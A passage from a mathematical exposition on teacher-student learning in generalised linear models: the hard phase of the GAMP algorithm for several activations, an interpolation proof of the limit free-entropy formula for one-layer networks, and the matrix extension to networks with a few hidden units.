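These are the two equations for the optimum, used as an iteration, so the fixed points of the iteration correspond to stationary points. In the regression example, the overlap starts at 0 and goes through 0.400, 0.476, 0.494 and 0.499 towards the optimal value 0.5. *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019) describes the same correspondence for the linear model.

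Sundeep Rangan proposed GAMP in 2011 and conjectured its state evolution rule. Javanmard and Montanari, in *State Evolution for General Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2012), gave a general theorem meant to include it, but Barbier and colleagues found too little detail on this case and listed the result only as a "claim". *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (2021) has a full theorem for generalised linear models. One of its conditions is that the update in step 2 is Lipschitz in the pre-activation, which noiseless sign labels do not satisfy as stated.

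### Where the algorithm falls short

Since both maps in the iteration are nondecreasing, an overlap that starts at zero climbs to the smallest fixed point and stops there. If this is also the maximiser $q^*$, GAMP is asymptotically optimal. For the perceptron with sparse Gaussian weights, this happens at every $\alpha$. With weights $\pm1$, however, the lower solution survives as a fixed point after it has lost the competition, and it disappears only at $\alpha\approx1.493$. Between the two thresholds the data determine the teacher, but GAMP does not find it. Barbier and colleagues call this the hard phase, and they locate it for several activations:

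| Activation | Weights | Perfect learning possible above | GAMP succeeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | ±1 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Absolute value | Gaussian | 1 | 1.128 |
| Absolute value | Half zero, half Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| ReLU, max(0, z) | 80% zero, 20% Gaussian | 0.4 | 0.589 |
| Symmetric door, sign(\|z\| − 0.6745) | ±1 | 1 | 1.566 |

The thresholds are values of $\alpha$. For the absolute value and ReLU, they are limits as $\Delta\to 0$, because the theorem requires $\Delta>0$ when labels are continuous.

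In the last row, the optimal student jumps from learning nothing to learning perfectly. The constant 0.6745 makes both labels equally likely, and since the activation is even, $q=0$ always solves the two equations. At that solution each label is a fair coin flip, so the logarithm of the number of survivors, divided by the number of weights, is $(1-\alpha)\ln2$. This reaches zero at $\alpha=1$, the smallest $\alpha$ at which the counting bound allows perfect learning.

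GAMP remains at the useless solution for longer. Expanding the equations around $q=0$ shows that this solution is stable as long as

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\mathrm{Var}(W^*\mid\tilde Y)-1\big)^2\Big]<1,$$

where the variance is that of the hidden Gaussian given one label at $q=0$. For the symmetric door the expectation is about 0.735, so GAMP does no better than guessing below $\alpha\approx1.36$. For the absolute value, the label leaves only the two candidates $\pm W^*$ and the variance is $W^{*2}$. The expectation is then 2, and the useless solution is stable up to $\alpha=\frac12$, however sparse the weights are.

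Barbier and colleagues also tested general-purpose methods. On the symmetric door, a neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more samples than GAMP needs. But on the perceptron with sparse Gaussian weights, a well-tuned logistic regression came close to the optimum.

Barbier and colleagues tended to conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats GAMP in the hard phase. Noiseless phase retrieval is a counterexample. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) analyses a polynomial-time algorithm that needs fewer samples than message passing. It is based on Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a lattice. According to *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022), lattice reduction works down to the information-theoretic threshold, which for Gaussian weights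 closes the gap between 1 and 1.128. But it does not tolerate noise, so the paper suggests the weaker conjecture that message passing is optimal among noise-tolerant polynomial-time algorithms. GAMP has been proved optimal among general first-order methods, a class of iterative algorithms, according to results cited by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models*.

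The assumption that input entries are independent is restrictive in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran phase retrieval on genomic data, where a message-passing algorithm designed for inputs with an arbitrary spectrum of singular values outperformed GAMP. Physicists have a formula for the optimal error with such inputs, and the algorithm's fixed points match it. But nobody has proved the formula in full generality, and Zhang and colleagues know of no successful application of adaptive interpolation to this case.

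## How is the derivative computed and the limit proved for a one-layer network?

The limit formula for a one-layer network combines two scalar problems. Estimating one weight gives $\psi$, and interpreting one label gives $\Psi$. A path that ends at this formula must separate the weights from one another and the labels from the weights. Rank-one matrix estimation needs only the first separation, so a single function $q(t)$ was enough. Barbier and Macris also used a one-variable potential for linear regression. For general activations, Barbier and colleagues use two functions, $q(t)$ and $r(t)$, and call the resulting convexity arguments crucial to finishing the proof.

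Until the last step, the prior has support in $[-M,M]$, the inputs are Gaussian, and the activation $\varphi$ is bounded with bounded first and second derivatives in the pre-activation. The labels also carry Gaussian noise, and dividing them by $\sqrt\Delta$ makes its variance 1. (In the limit, this shifts $f_d$ and $\alpha\Psi$ by the same constant.)

### A path with two sets of observations

At each $t$ between 0 and 1, the student receives $n$ labels and $d$ direct observations of the weights:

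$$Y_\mu\sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot\mid S_\mu)\quad(\mu\le n),\qquad y_i=\sqrt{R_1(t)}\,w_i^*+z_i\quad(i\le d),$$

$$S_\mu=\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{d}}\;X_\mu\cdot w^*+\sqrt{R_2(t)}\,V_\mu+\sqrt{\rho t-R_2(t)+2s}\;U^*_\mu .$$

Here $V_\mu$, $U^*_\mu$ and $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The student knows the inputs, the numbers $V_\mu$ and the functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. The weights $w^*$ and the numbers $U^*_\mu$ are hidden, so the student now has $d+n$ unknowns to infer. The strengths are

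$$R_1(t)=\varepsilon_1+\int_0^t r(v)\,dv,\qquad R_2(t)=\varepsilon_2+\int_0^t q(v)\,dv,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ lie between $s$ and $2s$, and $s$ tends slowly to zero as $d$ grows. The functions satisfy $r(t)\ge0$ and $0\le q(t)\le\rho$, which keeps the expression under the last square root nonnegative.

For typical weights the input term in $S_\mu$ has variance $(1-t)\rho$, so the total variance of $S_\mu$ is $\rho+2s$ at every $t$, and only the share from each term changes. Suppose the student's current overlap with the teacher is $q$. When $t$ increases by $dt$, the input term loses variance $\rho\,dt$, and the student could compute $q\,dt$ of it. If $q(t)$ equals this overlap, the path adds back $q\,dt$ through the known $V_\mu$ and $(\rho-q)\,dt$ through the hidden $U^*_\mu$. The labels stay equally predictable but carry less information about the weights, and the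 direct observations compensate for the loss at rate $r(t)$.

Michel Talagrand used similar paths for a perceptron without a teacher. He could prove that the overlap concentrates only for a limited range of parameters, in which the equations for $q$ and $r$ have a single solution. With a teacher, the overlap concentrates for all parameters, but the equations can have arbitrarily many solutions, and the path has to lead to the right one. Barbier and colleagues give this as their reason for using a more flexible path.

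To define the free entropy at $t$, write $s_\mu$ for the expression $S_\mu$ with a candidate $(w,U)$ in place of $(w^*,U^*)$, and let

$$e^{-H_t(w,U)}=\prod_{\mu=1}^nP_{\rm out}(Y_\mu\mid s_\mu)\prod_{i=1}^d\frac{e^{-\frac12(y_i-\sqrt{R_1}\,w_i)^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

The partition function $Z_t$ is the integral of $e^{-H_t(w,U)}$ over the prior for $w$ and the standard Gaussian law for $U$, and $f(t)=\frac1d\mathbb E\ln Z_t$.

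At $t=0$ the labels are those of the original network, apart from a perturbation of variance $2s$. The direct observations are almost pure noise, and each contributes minus the entropy of a standard Gaussian:

$$f(0)=f_d-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)+O(s).$$

At $t=1$ the inputs have dropped out. Each label depends only on its own $V_\mu$ and $U^*_\mu$, and each weight appears only in its own direct observation, so $\ln Z_1$ is a sum of $n+d$ independent terms. Hence

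$$f(1)=\psi\Big(\int_0^1r\,dt\Big)+\frac nd\,\Psi\Big(\int_0^1q\,dt\Big)-\frac\rho2\int_0^1r\,dt-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)+O(s).$$

The term with $\rho/2$ appears because $\psi$ leaves out the factor $e^{-y_i^2/2}$, and the mean square of $y_i$ is $1+\rho R_1$, which equals its variance when the prior has mean zero. Barbier and colleagues also omit the factors $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so their constant is $\frac12$ instead of $\frac12\ln(2\pi e)$.

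### The derivative line by line

Written out in full, the free entropy is

$$f(t)=\frac1d\,\mathbb E_{X,V}\int dY\,dy\int dP_0(w^*)\,\mathcal DU^*\;e^{-H_t(w^*,U^*)}\,\ln Z_t ,$$

where $\mathcal DU^*$ is the standard Gaussian measure. The parameter $t$ enters through the law of the data, $e^{-H_t(w^*,U^*)}$, and through $\ln Z_t$. Differentiating both with the data held fixed gives

$$f'(t)=-\frac1d\,\mathbb E\big[\partial_tH_t(w^*,U^*)\,\ln Z_t\big]-\frac1d\,\mathbb E\big\langle\partial_tH_t(w,U)\big\rangle .$$

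The last term is zero. The Nishimori identity lets us replace the posterior draw $(w,U)$ by the true values $(w^*,U^*)$, which leaves $\mathbb E[\partial_tH_t(w^*,U^*)]$. For fixed weights, inputs, $V$ and $U^*$, this expectation is minus the rate of change of the total probability of all possible data, and that probability is always 1.

For the remaining term, let $u_y(x)=\ln P_{\rm out}(y\mid x)$, let primes denote derivatives in $x$, and abbreviate $u'_{Y_\mu}(S_\mu)$ as $u'(S_\mu)$. Then

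$$-\partial_tH_t(w^*,U^*)=\sum_\mu\dot S_\mu\,u'(S_\mu)+\frac{r}{2\sqrt{R_1}}\sum_iw_i^*z_i ,$$

$$\dot S_\mu=\frac12\Big(-\frac{X_\mu\cdot w^*}{\sqrt{d(1-t)}}+\frac{q\,V_\mu}{\sqrt{R_2}}+\frac{(\rho-q)\,U^*_\mu}{\sqrt{\rho t-R_2+2s}}\Big).$$

Every term is now a Gaussian variable multiplied by $\ln Z_t$ and other factors, so we can integrate by parts.

**Inputs.** The entry $X_{\mu i}$ also appears in the data law, in $u'(S_\mu)$ and in $\ln Z_t$. Apart from a common factor $\sqrt{(1-t)/d}$, differentiating the data law produces $w_i^*u'(S_\mu)$, differentiating $u'(S_\mu)$ produces $w_i^*u''(S_\mu)$, and differentiating $\ln Z_t$ produces $\langle w_iu'(s_\mu)\rangle$. Summing over $i$ gives

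$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[X_\mu\cdot w^*\,u'(S_\mu)\ln Z_t\big]}{\sqrt{d(1-t)}}=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\|w^*\|^2}{d}\,D_\mu\ln Z_t\Big]+\mathbb E\big\langle Q\,u'(S_\mu)\,u'(s_\mu)\big\rangle ,$$

where $Q=\frac1dw\cdot w^*$ is the overlap and

$$D_\mu=u''(S_\mu)+u'(S_\mu)^2=\frac{P''_{\rm out}(Y_\mu\mid S_\mu)}{P_{\rm out}(Y_\mu\mid S_\mu)} .$$

**The added Gaussian numbers.** $V_\mu$ appears in the same three places as the inputs and gives the same two kinds of terms. The hidden $U^*_\mu$ is absent from $\ln Z_t$ once the data are fixed, because $Z_t$ integrates over every candidate $U$. It therefore gives only a term with $D_\mu$. The contributions to $\mathbb E[2\dot S_\mu u'(S_\mu)\ln Z_t]$ are:

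| Variable | Coefficient of $D_\mu\ln Z_t$ | Coefficient of $u'(S_\mu)\,u'(s_\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_\mu$ (known) | $-\Vert w^*\Vert^2/d$ | $-Q$ |
| $V_\mu$ (known) | $q$ | $q$ |
| $U^*_\mu$ (hidden) | $\rho-q$ | 0 |
| Sum | $\rho-\Vert w^*\Vert^2/d$ | $q-Q$ |

**Noise in the direct observations.** Substituting $y_i=\sqrt{R_1}\,w^*_i+z_i$ turns the exponent in $Z_t$ into $-\frac12\big(\sqrt{R_1}(w_i^*-w_i)+z_i\big)^2$. Integrating by parts over $z_i$ then gives

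$$\mathbb E\big[w_i^*z_i\ln Z_t\big]=-\sqrt{R_1}\,\big(\rho-\mathbb E[w_i^*\langle w_i\rangle]\big).$$

The direct observations thus contribute $-\frac r2(\rho-\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle)$ to $f'(t)$. Writing $\rho-Q$ as $(\rho-q)-(Q-q)$ and collecting everything, we obtain

$$f'(t)=-\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big\langle\Big(\frac1d\sum_\mu u'(s_\mu)\,u'(S_\mu)-r(t)\Big)\big(Q-q(t)\big)\Big\rangle+\frac{r(t)}2\big(q(t)-\rho\big)-\frac{A_d}2 ,$$

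$$A_d=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\|w^*\|^2}d-\rho\Big)\Big(\sum_\mu D_\mu\Big)\frac1d\ln Z_t\Big].$$

The first term is the remainder. In rank-one matrix estimation the remainder was a square, and its sign gave a lower bound for any constant path. Here it is a product of two different deviations and has no definite sign, so both bounds require the remainder to vanish. The product vanishes if one factor vanishes and the other stays bounded, so controlling $Q$ is enough. The sum over labels acts as a second overlap, and its mean at $t=1$ is $\frac{2n}d\Psi'(R_2(1))$ up to $O(s)$. This suggests choosing $r=2\alpha\Psi'(q)$, as the upper bound will do.

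### Why the norm of the weights leaves an error

The term $A_d$ appears because the path was built for weights with $\|w^*\|^2/d=\rho$, while the squared norm fluctuates. For weights $\pm1$ the equality holds exactly and $A_d=0$. For most other priors, $\|w^*\|^2/d-\rho$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The sum of the $D_\mu$ is of order $\sqrt n$, and $\frac1d\ln Z_t$ is of order one, so multiplying the three sizes gives a quantity that does not vanish.

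The cancellation comes from the mean of $D_\mu$. For every value of $S_\mu$,

$$\mathbb E[D_\mu\mid S_\mu,w^*]=\int P''_{\rm out}(y\mid S_\mu)\,dy=0,$$

because the integral of $P_{\rm out}(y\mid x)$ over $y$ is 1 for all $x$. Subtracting the constant $f(t)$ from $\frac1d\ln Z_t$ therefore leaves $A_d$ unchanged. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|A_d|\le\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\|w^*\|^2}d-\rho\Big)^2\Big(\sum_\mu D_\mu\Big)^2\Big]^{1/2}\,\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1d\ln Z_t\Big)^{1/2}.$$

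Given the pre-activations, the $D_\mu$ are independent with mean zero, so the expected square of their sum is at most $Cn$. The variance of $\|w^*\|^2/d$ is $\mathrm{Var}(w_1^{*2})/d$. The first factor is therefore bounded, and $A_d$ vanishes if the free entropy concentrates.

Barbier and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{Var}(\frac1d\ln Z_t)\le C/d$. For the Gaussian variables, they use the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent standard Gaussian variables by the expected squared length of its gradient. A single noise variable changes $\frac1d\ln Z_t$ at a rate of order $1/d$, and there are of order $d$ such variables. A single input entry changes it at a rate of order $d^{-3/2}$, and there are $nd$ entries. Each group therefore contributes order $1/d$ to the variance bound. They then average over the Gaussian variables and apply a bounded-difference inequality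 to the weights and the randomness inside the activation, as in the rank-one problem. This again gives a variance of order $1/d$, so $A_d=O(1/\sqrt d)$, uniformly in $t$ and in the choice of path.

### Cancelling the remainder

As in rank-one matrix estimation, the path is chosen so that $q(t)$ equals the mean overlap $\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle_t$. This overlap is a function $G_d(t,R_1(t),R_2(t))$ of the current strengths, so the choice gives a differential equation for $R_2$ and leaves $r(t)$ free.

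$G_d$ never decreases when either strength grows. Only the case of $R_2$ needs a new argument. Raising $R_2$ moves variance from the hidden $U^*_\mu$ to the known $V_\mu$. This has the same effect as splitting the hidden Gaussian into two independent parts and revealing one of them to the student, which cannot increase the error on the weights.

The overlap concentrates much as it does in the rank-one problem. With $s=\frac12d^{-1/16}$, the variance of $Q$, averaged over $t$ and over all $\varepsilon=(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$ in the square $[s,2s]^2$, is at most $Cd^{-1/8}$. The strengths now depend on two starting values, so the condition on the path is that it cannot shrink areas. At every $t$, the map from $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$ to $(R_1(t),R_2(t))$ must be smooth and invertible, with a Jacobian determinant of at least 1.

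Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the averaged remainder by

$$\frac12\Big(\text{mean of }\Big[\frac1d\sum_\mu u'(s_\mu)u'(S_\mu)-r\Big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\big(Cd^{-1/8}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The first factor is bounded because $|u'|$ is at most $(2\sup|\varphi|+|Z_\mu|)\sup|\varphi'|$, where $Z_\mu$ is the Gaussian noise in the label. The remainder is thus $O(d^{-1/16})$. Substituting the derivative and the two endpoints into $f(0)=f(1)-\int_0^1f'(t)\,dt$ cancels the terms with $\rho$ and leaves the sum rule

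$$f_d=\frac1{s^2}\int_{[s,2s]^2}\Big\{\psi\Big(\int_0^1r\,dt\Big)+\alpha\Psi\Big(\int_0^1q\,dt\Big)-\frac12\int_0^1r\,q\,dt\Big\}\,d\varepsilon+o(1).$$

The regression example from the previous section, with $\alpha=1$, $\Delta=\frac12$ and the optimum $q^*=\frac12$, $r^*=1$, shows the path at work. Take $q^*$ and $r^*$ as constant functions and ignore $s$. At $t$, the labels contain the signal with strength $1-t$ and hidden noise of variance $\frac12+\frac t2$. If the overlap is $\frac12$, the student's uncertainty about the other weights adds $\frac{1-t}2$ to the noise, for a total of 1. The labels are then worth a direct observation of strength $1-t$, and the actual direct observations have strength $t$. The total is 1 at every $t$, and a Gaussian weight observed with strength 1 has overlap $\frac12$, as assumed. The derivative is $\frac12\cdot1\cdot(\frac12-1)=-\frac14$ all along the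 path, so

$$f_d\to\psi(1)+\Psi(\tfrac12)-\tfrac12+\tfrac14\approx-1.516,$$

the value that the limit formula gave.

### The lower bound

Write $F(q,r)=\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{rq}2$ for the potential, and choose $r(t)=r$ for all $t$. Then $R_1(t)=\varepsilon_1+rt$, and $R_2$ solves

$$R_2'(t)=G_d\big(t,\;\varepsilon_1+rt,\;R_2(t)\big),\qquad R_2(0)=\varepsilon_2 .$$

This equation again has exactly one solution. Since $\varepsilon_2$ does not affect $R_1$, the Jacobian determinant is simply

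$$\frac{\partial R_2(t)}{\partial\varepsilon_2}=\exp\Big(\int_0^t\frac{\partial G_d}{\partial R_2}\,dv\Big)\ge1,$$

so the sum rule applies. With constant $r$, its right-hand side depends on $q(t)$ only through the mean $\bar q=\int_0^1q\,dt$, and the expression in braces equals $F(\bar q,r)$. Nobody knows $\bar q$, but it lies between 0 and $\rho$. Taking the worst case gives

$$f_d\ge\inf_{0\le q\le\rho}F(q,r)-o(1).$$

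This holds for every $r$ from 0 to $r_{\max}=2\alpha\Psi'(\rho)$. Larger values cannot improve the bound. For $r\ge r_{\max}$ the potential never increases with $q$, so the infimum is at $q=\rho$, and $F(\rho,r)$ never increases with $r$ because the slope of $\psi$ is at most $\rho/2$. Hence

$$\liminf_{d\to\infty}f_d\ge\sup_{r\ge0}\,\inf_{0\le q\le\rho}F(q,r).$$

### The upper bound

For the matching bound, let $r(t)=2\alpha\Psi'(q(t))$, again with $q(t)=\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle_t$. Both strengths now respond to the overlap:

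$$R_1'=2\alpha\Psi'(G_d),\qquad R_2'=G_d .$$

Liouville's formula gives the Jacobian determinant as

$$\exp\Big(\int_0^t\Big[2\alpha\Psi''(G_d)\,\frac{\partial G_d}{\partial R_1}+\frac{\partial G_d}{\partial R_2}\Big]dv\Big),$$

which is at least 1 if $\Psi$ is convex.

To see the convexity, let $m(y\mid x)$ be the density of a label when the student can compute the part $x=\sqrt q\,V$ of the pre-activation and averages over the rest. Two rounds of Gaussian integration by parts, together with the Nishimori identity, give

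$$\Psi'(q)=\frac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\partial_x\ln m)^2\big],\qquad \Psi''(q)=\frac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\partial_x^2\ln m)^2\big].$$

Barbier and colleagues write these expressions as posterior averages. Both expressions are nonnegative, so $\Psi$ is nondecreasing and convex. For linear regression, $\partial_x^2\ln m=-1/(\Delta+\rho-q)$, and the second formula gives the same result as differentiating $\Psi(q)=-\frac12\ln(2\pi e(\Delta+\rho-q))$ twice.

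The convexity of $\Psi$ has two further uses. Since $\psi$ and $\Psi$ are both convex, Jensen's inequality lets us move the integrals over $t$ outside them, which can only increase the expression in the sum rule:

$$\psi\Big(\int_0^1r\,dt\Big)+\alpha\Psi\Big(\int_0^1q\,dt\Big)-\frac12\int_0^1rq\,dt\;\le\;\int_0^1F\big(q(t),r(t)\big)\,dt .$$

At each $t$, the function $q\mapsto\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac12r(t)\,q$ is convex. Its derivative vanishes at $q=q(t)$, precisely because $r(t)=2\alpha\Psi'(q(t))$. So $q(t)$ minimises the potential for the current $r(t)$, and

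$$\int_0^1F\big(q(t),r(t)\big)\,dt=\int_0^1\inf_{0\le q\le\rho}F\big(q,r(t)\big)\,dt\;\le\;\sup_{r\ge0}\,\inf_{0\le q\le\rho}F(q,r).$$

Averaging over $\varepsilon$ preserves the inequality, and the upper bound meets the lower one.

### Exchanging the roles of q and r

The proof gives the limit as a supremum over $r$ of an infimum over $q$, the form Aubin and colleagues also use for networks with several hidden units. The theorem in the previous section instead takes the supremum over $q$ and the infimum over $r$. The two expressions are equal, but this does not follow from the usual minimax theorems, which change the order of the supremum and infimum for functions that are concave in one variable and convex in the other. Here $F$ is convex in each variable separately, and the supremum moves from $r$ to $q$ while the infimum moves from $q$ to $r$.

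The explanation is convex duality. Define

$$\hat\psi(q)=\sup_{r\ge0}\Big\{\frac{rq}2-\psi(r)\Big\},\qquad\hat\Psi(r)=\sup_{0\le q\le\rho}\Big\{\frac{rq}2-\alpha\Psi(q)\Big\}.$$

For nondecreasing convex functions, applying such a transform twice returns the original function, so $\psi(r)=\sup_q\{\frac{rq}2-\hat\psi(q)\}$, and likewise for $\alpha\Psi$. Therefore

$$\sup_r\inf_qF=\sup_r\big\{\psi(r)-\hat\Psi(r)\big\}=\sup_{r,\,q}\Big\{\frac{rq}2-\hat\psi(q)-\hat\Psi(r)\Big\}=\sup_q\big\{\alpha\Psi(q)-\hat\psi(q)\big\}=\sup_q\inf_rF .$$

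The two suprema in the middle expression can be taken in either order. $\Psi$ is defined only up to $q=\rho$, so Barbier and colleagues extend it beyond $\rho$ with a straight line and check that the extra range changes neither side.

In the regression example both one-variable problems have explicit solutions. Minimising over $r$ first leaves the function

$$\tfrac12\big[q+\ln(1-q)\big]-\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e(\tfrac32-q)\big),$$

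whose maximum is at $q=\frac12$. Minimising over $q$ first leaves, for $r$ between $\frac23$ and 2,

$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\frac r2+\ln\frac r{1+r}\Big]-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e),$$

whose maximum is at $r=1$. Both maxima equal $-1.516$.

Convexity also explains why the limit is the largest value of $F$ among the solutions of $q=2\psi'(r)$ and $r=2\alpha\Psi'(q)$. If $(q,r)$ is a solution, then $r$ minimises the convex function $\psi(r)-\frac{rq}2$, so $F(q,r)$ is one of the values in the supremum over $q$. Conversely, when the labels carry any information about the pre-activation, a pair that attains the supremum satisfies both equations, possibly with $r=\infty$.

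### Removing the strong assumptions

Barbier and colleagues remove the extra assumptions one at a time. They mostly work with the mutual information, which is easier than the free entropy to compare between two models. For priors without bounded support, they cite an approximation argument by Lelarge and Miolane and omit the details.

For a smooth activation that vanishes outside a bounded region, the proof replaces the Gaussian entries of the inputs one by one with entries from another law of mean zero and variance one. This is Lindeberg's method for proving the central limit theorem. In a Taylor expansion of the free entropy in a single entry, the terms up to second order have the same average under both laws. The third derivative is at most of order $d^{-5/2}$, because the normalisation of the free entropy gives a factor $1/d$ and the scaling of the inputs gives three factors $1/\sqrt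 d$. There are $nd$ entries, so the total change is $O(1/\sqrt d)$.

A discontinuous or unbounded activation $\varphi$ can be approximated by a smooth function $\hat\varphi$ that vanishes outside a bounded region and differs from $\varphi$ by at most $\eta$ in mean square under the law of the pre-activation. Because both sets of labels contain Gaussian noise, replacing $\varphi$ with $\hat\varphi$ changes the mutual information by at most a constant times $n\sqrt\eta$. The value of the scalar problem for one label changes by at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$. The formula holds for $\hat\varphi$, so its error for $\varphi$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$. Since $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, the formula also holds for $\varphi$. This step covers the sign function and linear regression.

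When labels are discrete, the noise variance $\Delta$ can be taken to zero. The possible labels can be numbered by integers, such as 0 and 1 for a perceptron. Rounding a label with added Gaussian noise then recovers the integer unless the noise exceeds $\frac12$ in size, which becomes extremely unlikely as $\Delta$ shrinks. Barbier and colleagues show that noise of variance $\Delta\le1$ changes the mutual information between weights and labels by at most $100\,n\,e^{-1/(16\Delta)}$. At $\Delta=0.005$ this is less than 0.0004 nats per label. The bound per label does not depend on $d$, so the limits $d\to\infty$ and $\Delta\to0$ can be taken in either order, and the formula holds for the noiseless perceptron.

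## What is proved for a network with a few hidden units?

A network with $p$ hidden units has $p$ weight vectors to learn, so its overlap with the teacher is a $p\times p$ matrix. Aubin and colleagues extended the one-layer theorem to this case, and most of the proof carries over with matrices in place of numbers. The hard step is showing that the adaptive path does not shrink volumes. For $p=1$ this follows from an information argument, but for $p\ge2$ they had to assume part of it, so their theorem is conditional.

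### The formula with matrices

Keep $p$ fixed while $d$ and $n$ grow with $\alpha=n/d$ fixed. Let $W_i^*\in\mathbb R^p$ be the weights that connect input $i$ to the $p$ hidden units. The vectors $W_1^*,\dots,W_d^*$ are independent draws from a prior $P_0$ on $\mathbb R^p$, so weights attached to the same input may be correlated. The labels are

$$Y_\mu=\varphi\Big(\frac{W^*X_\mu}{\sqrt d},A_\mu\Big)+\sqrt\Delta\,Z_\mu ,$$

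where $\varphi$ now takes $p$ pre-activations. The second layer is part of $\varphi$, and the student knows it. The function $\varphi$ can also contain further layers, as long as the student knows their weights and the number of units stays fixed.

For symmetric matrices, write $A\preceq B$ if $B-A$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Let $\rho=\mathbb E[W_1^*W_1^{*\mathsf T}]$. The two scalar problems of the one-layer formula become problems in $p$ dimensions. In one of them, the student estimates the vector $W_1^*$ from $y=r^{1/2}W_1^*+z$, where the strength $r$ is a positive semidefinite matrix:

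$$\psi(r)=\mathbb E\ln\int dP_0(w)\,\exp\Big(y^{\mathsf T}r^{1/2}w-\tfrac12w^{\mathsf T}rw\Big).$$

In the other, the student interprets one label $\tilde Y$ that depends on a known Gaussian vector $V$ and a hidden one $U^*$, through $q^{1/2}V+(\rho-q)^{1/2}U^*$:

$$\Psi(q)=\mathbb E\ln\int\frac{du\,e^{-\|u\|^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{p/2}}\;P_{\rm out}\big(\tilde Y\,\big|\,q^{1/2}V+(\rho-q)^{1/2}u\big).$$

The theorem states that

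$$\lim_{d\to\infty}f_d=\sup_{r\succeq0}\;\inf_{0\preceq q\preceq\rho}\Big[\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(rq)\Big].$$

With $p=2$, each of $q$ and $r$ has three free entries, and the integrals are two-dimensional. The theorem has four hypotheses:

- The prior has bounded support.
- The function $\varphi$ is bounded and twice continuously differentiable in the pre-activations, with bounded first and second derivatives.
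- The inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and $\Delta>0$.
- A condition called Assumption 1 holds. It concerns the interpolating model and appears below.

Aubin and colleagues point out that the approximation arguments of Barbier and colleagues relax the first three conditions. The prior then needs only a finite second moment, $\varphi$ may contain sign functions, the inputs may follow other distributions with a finite third moment, and $\Delta$ may be zero if the labels are discrete. These arguments do not remove Assumption 1.

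### What changes in the proof

The path again mixes labels with direct observations of the weights. At each $t$ the student receives

$$Y_\mu\sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot\mid S_\mu),\qquad y_i=R_1(t)^{1/2}\,W_i^*+z_i ,$$

$$S_\mu=\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{d}}\;W^*X_\mu+R_2(t)^{1/2}V_\mu+\big(\rho t-R_2(t)+2sI\big)^{1/2}U_\mu^* .$$

Here $R_1(t)=\varepsilon_1+\int_0^tr$ and $R_2(t)=\varepsilon_2+\int_0^tq$ are matrices whose starting values $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have eigenvalues between $s$ and $2s$. Since $q(v)\preceq\rho$ for every $v$, the matrix under the last square root is positive semidefinite.

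Matrix square roots make the derivative harder to compute. If $M(t)$ does not commute with its derivative $M'$, then the derivative of $M^{1/2}$ is not $\frac12M^{-1/2}M'$. We only have

$$M'=M^{1/2}\,(M^{1/2})'+(M^{1/2})'\,M^{1/2}.$$

Integrating by parts over $V_\mu$ produces terms of the form $\mathrm{Tr}\big[(R_2^{1/2})'R_2^{1/2}B\big]$ with a symmetric matrix $B$. Transposing inside the trace swaps the two factors without changing the value, so the term equals half of $\mathrm{Tr}[R_2'B]=\mathrm{Tr}[q(t)B]$. One of the matrices $B$ involves both the teacher and a posterior draw, and it is symmetric only after averaging, by the Nishimori identity.

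The derivative of the free entropy then has the same form as for one layer, with products replaced by traces:

$$f'(t)=-\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big\langle\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\Big(\frac1d\sum_\mu\nabla u(s_\mu)\nabla u(S_\mu)^{\mathsf T}-r(t)\Big)\big(Q-q(t)\big)\Big]\Big\rangle+\frac12\mathrm{Tr}\big[r(t)(q(t)-\rho)\big]+o(1).$$

As before, $u=\ln P_{\rm out}$ and $s_\mu$ is $S_\mu$ with a posterior draw in place of the true values. The gradients are vectors with $p$ components. The error from the fluctuating norm of the weights also becomes a trace, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the one-layer proof still shows that this error vanishes.

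To cancel the remainder, the path should satisfy $q(t)=\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle_t$. For a single posterior draw, the overlap $Q$ is generally not a symmetric matrix. Its mean is symmetric, because the Nishimori identity gives

$$\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle=\frac1d\sum_i\mathbb E\big[\langle w_i\rangle\langle w_i\rangle^{\mathsf T}\big].$$

The difference $\rho-\mathbb E\langle Q\rangle$ is the average error covariance of the posterior means, so it is positive semidefinite, and the choice of $q(t)$ is admissible.

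All $p^2$ entries of $Q$ must now concentrate together, which Barbier's 2019 theorem on matrix overlaps guarantees. The expected sum of the entries' squared deviations, averaged over $t$ and the starting matrices, is at most $Cd^{-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma>0$. The constant $C$ depends on $p$, and the bound on the other factor of the remainder diverges as $p$ grows, so the proof does not cover widths that increase with $d$.

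### The volume condition

As in the one-layer proof, the concentration theorem applies only if the map from $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$ to $(R_1(t),R_2(t))$ has a Jacobian determinant $J(t)\ge1$. Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are symmetric $p\times p$ matrices with $p(p+1)/2$ independent entries each, so the map acts on $p(p+1)$ numbers, or six for $p=2$.

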